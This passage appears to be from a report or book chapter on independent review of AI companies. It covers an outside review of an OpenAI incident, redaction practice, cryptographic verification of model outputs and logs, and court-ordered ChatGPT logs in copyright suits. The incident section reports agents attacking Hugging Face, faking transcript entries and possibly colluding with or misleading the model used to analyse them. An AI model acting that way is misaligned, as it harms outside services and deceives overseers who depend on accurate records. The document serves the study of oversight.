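The reviewers' worst early problem was the sample. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later about 200 more. To find out how much these left out, they compared them with a second record, the message board that the agents had used:

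1. They picked 100 messages from the board at random.
2. They identified the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face.
3. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each of these.

They found three of the 15, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%, so the first transcripts had left out most of the relevant activity.

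OpenAI responded by inviting the reviewers back and supplying 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple text search that the reviewers could inspect. Another round of tracing suggested that the enlarged set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any reviewer can use this method to test a company's sample if there is a fuller record to compare it with. The method can't reveal what is missing from both records, and OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

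Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the reviewers to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They acknowledge that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because about 7% contained entries that the agents had faked, although the fakes the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests.

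The reviewers also couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could study what the model had done, but not test whether it would do the same under different instructions.

To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed the public report to include only 30 extracts of the models' raw reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They submitted their main drafts on 1, 7 and 19 August, and the final report came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own account.

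The delay improved the report. The first two drafts described what the reviewers couldn't conclude from incomplete data, and after each one OpenAI invited them back. Early on, OpenAI had refused their request for a broader set of records because assembling it would take too long. It probably changed its mind partly because the published report would have called its data incomplete. A reviewer who can secure only one right should consider asking to describe what was missing, since this reveals few secrets and gives the company a reason to fill the gaps.

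Critics of the review objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One found it unacceptable to analyse the transcripts with a model that had taken part, since the method would fail completely if models were colluding. Another argued that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the text, withhold free credits or not invite the same people again. That critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary. Other readers replied that a limited outside account was still much better than having only OpenAI's.

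Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected some of their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting. They still stand by their substantive claims and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data.

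The critics are right about the terms, and the footnote shows that the pressure was real. But such pressure is more likely to soften a report's tone than to change a count of transcripts. Readers have good reason to rely on the report's factual answers to the seven questions, but less reason to rely on its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

### When the company redacts most of the evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic had much more time than the OpenAI review, but readers can see less of its evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

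Some of the evidence is public. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

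Outsiders can debate the index figures but can't properly judge the overall conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason combines a commercial interest in staying ahead of competitors with a safety concern that faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, and is unrelated to users' privacy or copyright. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

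Both harms are plausible, but a limited or delayed release could reduce them. Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would report whether it supports METR's conclusion. It could also set a date for publishing the evidence, because details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors a few years later.

A second opinion would be especially valuable here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the OpenAI reviewers, makes a more general case for publishing such evidence. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could clearly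 confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. With methods this immature, other researchers need to see the evidence to find an evaluator's mistakes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the opposing case that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the information privately and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works best when evaluators can publish enough of their reasoning for readers to follow the argument, and the November redactions partly prevented this.

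Private access let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements against figures that outsiders could not see. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

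The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

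### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR's reports now begin with a short redaction statement. In November it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

METR didn't always have the right to share its findings outside the companies it worked with. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no such right. METR therefore asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

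The statements differ a good deal in what they reveal:

| Review | What the company could do | What the reviewers reported |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies, early 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
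| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Redact any part, or veto publication | No redactions |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

The first row draws on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and METR's summary of how it worked with the companies. The third row is from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

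Anthropic could have stopped the publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review, so its lack of redactions doesn't necessarily make it the most trustworthy of the four. If a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it was willing to release. Several clean reviews are then weak evidence, because nobody outside the company knows how many others there were. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they didn't change any conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. They also call their review relatively lightweight, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal report.

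Anthropic has since given METR broader terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Removing the veto stops Anthropic from blocking publication but doesn't prevent heavy redaction, as the November assessment shows.

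A redaction statement still rests on the reviewers' judgement of what was important. Readers can't check that judgement, but they can ask for a few details. METR's November report has a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more useful than a single sentence because readers can see which parts of the argument rest on evidence withheld from them.

Reviewers can also comment on what a company leaves out of its own public reports. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave non-public evidence out of its February 2026 report, which relied substantially on that evidence. An outside review of a report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer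 approved the omissions.

### How the cases compare with proposed standards

Two proposals from 2026 describe what access outside reviewers should have. Charnock and colleagues recommend matching access to the stakes and define three levels. At AL1, evaluators get black-box access to the model and minimal information about it. At AL2, they get grey-box access and substantial information, and at AL3, white-box access and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues also consider how much time evaluators have.

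The OpenAI review doesn't fit any of these levels. The reviewers had over a thousand transcripts with the models' full reasoning, which is far more than minimal information, but they couldn't prompt the main model, so their access to it was below AL1. Anthropic's pilot is also hard to place. Anyone can query Claude, but the teams needed information about its users and received it only as totals. Reviews like these should state their model access, information and time separately, because a single level would hide the weakest of the three.

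Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier AI audits covers companies as well as models. METR's November assessment comes fairly close to the second of their four assurance levels in its length, staff interviews and use of unredacted internal documents. But it covered only one subject, while their audits would check a company's safety claims more widely. The OpenAI review lasted six days, and even a first-level audit would take weeks. However, its transcripts are the kind of record Brundage and colleagues expect at the second level.

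The reviewers at OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but like auditors at either of those levels, they mostly had to rely on what the company told them.

Neither set of levels covers how much of the evidence readers will see. A company could grant AL3 access and then redact most of what the evaluators learned, leaving the public less to check than a modest black-box test published in full would. Anyone comparing reviews should therefore record the redaction terms as well as the level of access.

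OpenAI also provided API credits worth about as much as an entire first-level audit would cost by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Few university groups could have paid for that analysis themselves. METR might have been able to, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Paying for its own computing would remove one source of dependence on the companies it reviews, but METR would still have needed OpenAI to raise its limits on how fast the reviewers could use the model and to switch off safety filters that were blocking their analysis.

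## Proving a claim without releasing the records

The reviewers who spent six days at OpenAI couldn't prove that the transcripts they received were the ones the company's servers had recorded. Bucknall and colleagues say an evaluator may need assurance that the information a developer hands over is accurate. Differential privacy, secure enclaves, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can help an outsider rely less on the company's word while most or all of the records stay private.

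At best, each of these techniques works even when a company is determined to cheat, a standard Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade verification". But each meets that standard for only one part of a claim, so readers need to know which part.

### Differential privacy

A minimum group size, such as the 100 users that OpenAI requires, doesn't fully protect the people in a count. Suppose a company publishes that 140 users in a town discussed depression, and that the number is 139 when nurses with twins are excluded. Both groups are larger than 100, but a landlord whose tenant is the town's only nurse with twins can subtract one count from the other and learn that she discussed it.

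Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every published number. The definition compares two versions of the data, D and D′, one with a particular person's records and one without them. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including the tenant's conversations makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. Unlike de-identification, this limit guarantees that the landlord learns very little about her from the result, whatever he already knows.

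The noise added to a count of people usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14, which is too much to tell reliably whether the true count is 139 or 140.

| True count | Range that holds 95% of published counts | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
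|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,970 to 20,030 | 0.07% |
| 700 | 670 to 730 | 2% |
| 20 | −10 to 50 | 71% |

The noise barely changes a count of 20,000, but it makes a count of 20 too unreliable to use, with a 7% chance that the noisy count is below zero.

A rare harm can still show up in a very large population, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of users. If 700 of a million users show signs of mania, the published count will usually be within about 4% of the truth. In smaller groups, the same noise is a larger share of the count. At the same rate, about 21 of 30,000 users aged 18 or 19 would be affected. If a new model doubled that number, the increase would be about as large as the noise in the comparison, so a regulator worried about teenagers could easily miss it.

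Two other things increase the noise needed. If the company counts conversations and allows up to 50 per person, one person can change the count by 50, and the standard deviation rises to about 700. The values of ε for different results about the same people also add up. A hundred counts at 0.1 each give a total of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. To keep the total at 0.1, the company would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 to each count.

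A company could use a larger ε for the few harms that matter most. At ε = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a count of 20 is usable. However, a result could be up to 2.7 times as likely with a person's records as without them. For a serious harm, accepting this weaker privacy guarantee seems better than publishing a useless number or none.

Differential privacy protects the people in the data, but it provides no evidence that the claim is true. A company can miscount, or invent a count, and then add the correct noise. Outsiders still have to trust the records, the classifier and the arithmetic. The technique takes almost no computing power, but the noise makes the published figures less accurate. Tlaie and Farrell include differential privacy among the safeguards for outside evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic describe minimum group sizes for their usage reports instead.

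### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the server shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. An auditor could use one to test a closed model with secret questions:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and calculates the share it refuses. Both of them read the code.
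2. The chip loads the program and calculates its hash.
3. The developer sends in the model's weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the percentage.
5. The chip signs the percentage and the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
6. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and checks that the hash belongs to the agreed program.

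The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so they can't end up in its training data. The same arrangement could be used to run a classifier over private logs and release a single count.

The signature shows that the agreed program produced this result on a genuine chip, but not that the chip is secure. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model produced a reply, criticizes enclaves for moving trust to the chip vendor. The auditor has to rely on the vendor's keys, its firmware and its protection against side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing. This is a concern in an audit because the developer usually has the machine in its own building.

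The developer could also feed the enclave a different model or an edited log. The program can include a hash of its inputs in the signed result, but that helps only if someone already has the hash of the genuine model or log.

Companies already use this kind of hardware for AI. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on a technology company's blog, cites Google's Private AI Compute as an example in production. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design, developed with Pattern Labs, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read users' data. Anthropic says it is still researching and building this technology. Both systems are meant mainly to keep data private, and an outsider would need the developer's agreement to run a test inside one.

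An enclave runs ordinary code, so the test should take little more computation than usual. More of the effort probably goes into writing a program that both sides accept and that can't leak anything beyond the agreed result. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips.

### Commitments

With a commitment, a company publishes a fingerprint of its records before anyone asks to see them, so that it can't quietly change them later. For interaction logs, it could work like this:

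1. Each night, the company attaches a random number to every record and hashes the two together. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short record and testing the guess.
2. It hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. The whole structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root.
3. The company publishes the root.
4. Later, an outsider picks records at random. For each one, the company shows the record, its random number and the neighbouring codes on the path to the root.
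5. The outsider recalculates the root. If the record has changed, the result won't match.

With 10 million records, the path has 24 steps, so opening a record takes only 24 extra codes.

Suppose the company publishes a root in June, then in September rewrites some records to hide harmful replies and calculates a statistic from the edited log. An outsider asks it to open 500 of the records behind the statistic. If the company altered a share f of the records behind the statistic, the chance of picking at least one altered record among n is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

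| Share of records altered | Chance that 500 openings catch it | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | About 300 |
| 0.07% | 30% | About 4,300 |
| 0.01% | 5% | About 30,000 |

Rare harms are hard to check this way too. If conversations with signs of mania made up 0.07% of the log, the company could rewrite every one of them and still have a 70% chance of passing a check of 500 records.

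*OVIG* (2026), which uses commitments to audit training runs, sets out the assumptions behind this kind of check: the provider can't change its commitments, can't predict which parts an auditor will choose, and has to keep the evidence available. Without the second assumption, the check in the example above would fail. If a program worked out the 500 picks from the June root, the company would know in June which records to leave alone.

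Even a perfect check can't show that the logs were complete, because the root covers only the records the company put into the tree. If the company dropped 1% of conversations before publishing the root, an outsider could open every remaining record correctly and find nothing wrong. The transcripts that OpenAI first gave its reviewers could have passed such a check, although they left out most of the relevant activity. A false record would also pass if the company had put it into the tree.

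To find an omission, an outsider needs a record the company doesn't control. A chatbot could give users a signed receipt for each conversation, and users could later ask the company to show where that conversation sits in the tree. If the company had dropped 1% of conversations at random, checking 500 randomly chosen receipts would reveal an omission with the same 99.3% probability. But the people who keep receipts wouldn't be a random sample, and a dishonest company would drop the conversations of people who seemed unlikely to check.

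The opened records aren't private, so they need the same supervised reading as any other sample of conversations. *OVIG* also provides no data privacy during disputes.

Commitments take little compute, since a computer can hash millions of records quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses them to check a model's computation. The provider commits to the intermediate numbers from a run, and the checker opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds but lowers the chance of catching any one false run. The experiments include Llama-2-7B, which is small by current standards. Research on AI has mostly applied commitments to weights, computations and training, but a company could use the same tools to commit to its user logs.

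### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The provider of a closed model could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights once, then prove that the model with that fingerprint produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone could check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

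These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but a provider claims that the last number is 21. The checker can expose this without multiplying A by B:

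1. Pick two random numbers, say (3, 7).
2. Multiply B by them to get (6, 38), then multiply A by that result to get (82, 170).
3. Multiply the claimed product by (3, 7) to get (82, 177).
4. The results differ, so the claimed product is wrong.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to calculate the product the usual way. The check misses an error if the random numbers happen to cancel it, which is extremely unlikely when the checker draws them from a large enough range. Full proof systems apply related checks to every step of the model. They work on numbers that the provider has committed to, and add random masks so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

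Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another that took 803 seconds for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At the second rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and elsewhere and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Song's FlashProve-Next appeared in the same month, as did Sable, which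 Solberg describes in *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model in the test | Speed | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second, on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | One proof in 450 seconds | Meant to, but Song lists part of the argument as open |

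The difference in size between the first two models is misleading, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares other published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The systems that had a baseline for comparison ran 10 to 1,000 times slower than the model alone.

FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, which is too much for every reply but practical for spot checks. If a provider committed to all its replies and an outsider then chose one in a thousand for proof, the extra GPU time would be 7% to 9.5%. At Sable's rates, proving a benchmark run of 500 answers totaling half a million tokens would take about three hours and cost about $8. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak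 after about 20,000 of them. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models, which outsiders can already run themselves.

Other researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, and its largest test was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces proofs about training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest model, a challenge of 512 tokens, which is a tiny part of a training run, took 131 seconds, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights.

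None of these tests used a leading closed model. Anthropic calls its work "intermediate progress". Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding, says it has made zero-knowledge proofs practical, but labels its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze.

### How closely a proof matches the service

A valid proof can cover less than a customer would expect. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, the one the model ranks most likely to come next. Solberg, whose company built Sable, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short would pass as a complete one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks all the tokens, the sampling and the point where the reply stops.

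Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can change with the hardware or with the other requests running at the same time. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version, it differs at 13.7%. Over a hundred tokens, the two versions' replies would almost certainly diverge. The whole-number version's answers aren't necessarily worse. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and maths. But a company that proves the whole-number version and serves the original hasn't proved anything about the replies its customers receive.

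Song considers this the fundamental flaw of full proofs. FlashProve-Next instead leaves the normal service unchanged, records its computation, and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. However, with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would affect far more than half. Lowering this limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

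With any of these systems, a harmful or false reply can have a valid proof. The proofs are most useful for showing that customers get the same model an auditor tested, which a version ID can't show on its own.

### When the claim depends on someone's judgement

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every claim that depends on an outside judgement or experiment. For example, a computer can't settle whether a user showed signs of mania, though it can check whether a model produced a reply.

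One argument that some claims cannot be proved without revealing a secret uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep its label secret. To learn any entry, a person has to give the row's label to an outside source. If a proof could convince a checker who never asked about the secret row, a cheat could choose any row, pretend that its entries were all zeros, and send the same messages as an honest prover. The checker would then accept a false claim. To avoid this, the checker has to ask about the secret row, which requires knowing its label.

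The result doesn't rule out proving some claims of this kind, but doing so is difficult. For example, an outsider who wants a second opinion on a user's mental state has to show the conversation to another clinician.

To get round this problem, Chiesa and colleagues also suggest having the person who makes the judgement sign it. If clinicians read the conversations of 300 flagged users and signed a verdict on each, together with the hash of the record, the company could prove that 116 of the verdicts were "affected" without showing anyone else a conversation. The clinicians would still see the text, and outsiders would have to trust them to judge honestly and keep their signing keys safe. Trusting a few named clinicians seems much easier than trusting the company's own classifier.

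### Can a proof make accountability worse?

Paris and colleagues think technical verification can do harm. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to make it checkable by computer, and Paris and colleagues argue that these simplifications rest on shared assumptions that nobody has examined. In their view, the resulting methods contain systematic fallacies that dishonest developers can exploit, and the public then trusts a process that doesn't deserve it.

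Suppose a company makes a cryptographic commitment to its logs and proves that its classifier flagged 0.07% of the users in them. The proof is valid, but the company left everyone under 18 out of the logs, and the classifier misses half of the people in distress. Before the proof, readers knew they had only the company's word for the figure, and some were asking for access. Now the company can respond that cryptographers have already checked the figure.

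Defenders of verification can reasonably reply that a proof is meant to settle only part of the question. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer follows its stated principles, and that verifiable claims would help them hold it accountable. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also gives proofs a limited role. Each one covers a well-defined statement about a model and its inputs, and auditors use it as evidence when deciding whether a company complies with the rules. If a proof rules out a swapped model or an edited log, auditors have more time to ask who is missing from the data and what counts as distress.

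This reply works when an auditor or regulator can choose the statement to be proved, or reject the company's choice. It is much weaker when a company decides what to prove and then advertises the result, and voluntary proofs will probably start that way. Paris and colleagues still support verification, but want to combine technical checks with non-technical ones, which is close to what the better defenders propose.

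A company could avoid much of the confusion by publishing its headline figure alongside the exact statement it proved. In the example, that would be "our classifier flagged 0.07% of the adult users in the log we committed to on 1 June". On the four-step grade, that calculation could fairly count as reproduced. The claims that the log is complete, that the classifier is accurate and that 0.07% of users are in distress would still be "asserted only".

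## Checking claims about copied text through court-ordered logs

A company that proves a claim voluntarily chooses which claim to prove, but in a lawsuit its opponents help decide what is examined, and a judge can overrule its reasons for withholding records. The New York Times and four other news plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copying their articles, and a group of authors is suing over 212 books. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduces this text, they have obtained court orders for more than 100 million users' conversations.

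### How a filter hides what a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if its weights allow it to reproduce the passage closely. A chatbot built on that model may still almost never regurgitate the passage to a user, because safeguards block it.

In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) describes four measures to keep its models from memorising or reproducing text. The company removes repeated passages from the training text, since a model is far more likely to memorise a sequence it has seen many times. It adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, and later trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, software screens each reply as the model writes it.

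Comparing every reply with trillions of words of training text would take too long, so OpenAI uses a shortcut called a Bloom filter. In general, a Bloom filter works like this:

1. The company lists the sequences it wants to block and sets up a long row of zeros.
2. It puts each sequence through several hash functions. Each function picks one position in the row, and the company changes the digit there to 1.
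3. The software hashes each new sequence in the same way. If any of its positions still holds a 0, the sequence isn't on the list. If they all hold a 1, it probably is.

Suppose the row has ten positions, and a blocked sentence sets positions 2, 5 and 9 to 1. A sentence that maps to 2, 5 and 7 passes because position 7 is still 0. A harmless sentence that maps to 2, 5 and 9 is wrongly flagged as a match. The filter always catches an exact copy of a blocked sentence, but a copy with one word changed will usually map to different positions and pass.

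OpenAI built its list by running internal tests to find text that its models were prone to regurgitate. The filter therefore covers the passages that an outside tester would most want to find. If the tester gets no copied text, the model may not have memorised any, or the filter may have blocked it. Logs recorded after the filter was added are also poor evidence of what the model has memorised, though they are good evidence of what users receive.

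Conversations from before the filter was added would reveal more about the model, as would the number of replies the filter has blocked. A company could publish that number without releasing any conversations, although false alarms would make it somewhat too high.

### How much text the experts extracted

Outsiders can also measure memorisation by trying to make a model reproduce particular works. Researchers have extracted thousands of copied words from other leading closed models, as Christakis reported. In the lawsuits, experts for both sides ran such tests. The results below come from the brief in the authors' case and from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief in the news case, so OpenAI chose how to present even the plaintiffs' results.

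| Who ran the test | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, with prompts about 710 random news works | More than 68,000 replies | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, trying hard to extract 19 news works | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the works' content on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of their works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |
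| The authors' expert | More than 5.3 million prompts | Longest continuous passage 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

These results make it unlikely that the tested models would reproduce a typical news article in full. But the averages could be this low even if the models copied some works extensively. If a model reproduced 44% of one of the 19 works and none of the other 18, the average would still be 2.3%. A small percentage can also amount to many works. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A share just under 2.6% for the three groups of publishers would therefore mean more than 150,000 works.

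OpenAI points out that the passage from *A Game of Thrones* is only 0.62% of the book, but that figure covers just the longest single run of reproduced text. A model that reproduced a hundred separate 1,000-word passages would have copied about a third of the book and still scored lower on this measure.

The plaintiffs' experts had access to GPT models that the public can't use, and to settings available only in the API. That makes their tests better at revealing what the models had memorised, but less like ordinary use. The models in the authors' case range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

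### The fight over 20 million conversations

The publishers needed the logs to learn what ordinary users receive. In their July 2026 motion to have OpenAI penalised, News Plaintiffs (2026) say they originally asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the first demand, made in May 2025, at 1.4 billion. OpenAI objected to the technical burden of supplying 120 million and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

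A sample of 120 million conversations instead of 20 million would have given a more precise estimate of the overall copying rate. At the rate OpenAI's expert later reported, 20 million conversations contain 24 instances of verbatim copying, with a margin of error of roughly 40% either way. A sample of 120 million would contain about 144, with a margin of 16%. The reduction mattered more for small publishers. An expert for The Intercept put the rate for its articles at one in 50 million conversations, so 20 million would probably contain no copies, while 120 million would contain two or three.

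The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had ever promised to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI proposed a narrower release, and in a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered to find potentially relevant conversations by methods including n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles. OpenAI (2025) later argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims.

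Even if that percentage is right, the unrelated conversations are still needed to calculate a rate, because 24 copies in 20 million conversations is a far lower rate than 24 in 20,000. OpenAI could have supplied the total along with the matches, which would have exposed far fewer users. But the publishers would then have had to trust OpenAI's search, which could miss close paraphrases.

In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers and held that OpenAI should produce all 20 million conversations whether or not it had agreed to. OpenAI had not explained why the court's existing confidentiality order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. She gave the company until 14 November or seven days after it finished removing personal details.

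OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. News Plaintiffs (2025) replied that the privacy concern was a pretext for withholding evidence. Wang refused in December, noting that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the entire sample. She reasoned that OpenAI had either meant to produce the sample and changed its mind, or never meant to and had de-identified it as a tactic or for some unexplained reason. She thought neither reflected well on the company. Her reasoning doesn't rule out a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI prepared the whole sample in case it lost.

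OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the order, which gave the logs to the authors as well as the publishers. According to the publishers' summary of the ruling, Stein held that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. This makes disclosure easier to obtain than it would be if the court had to ask whether a narrower release would be enough.

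OpenAI says it gave access under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. The orders therefore gave the other side's lawyers and experts access to the conversations, but did not make them public.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered a second release two months later, on 9 March, of 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced its filter against regurgitation. These logs were the most likely to show what the models had memorised, and the publishers had not known for certain what they were until OpenAI's witness testified.

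### The motion for sanctions

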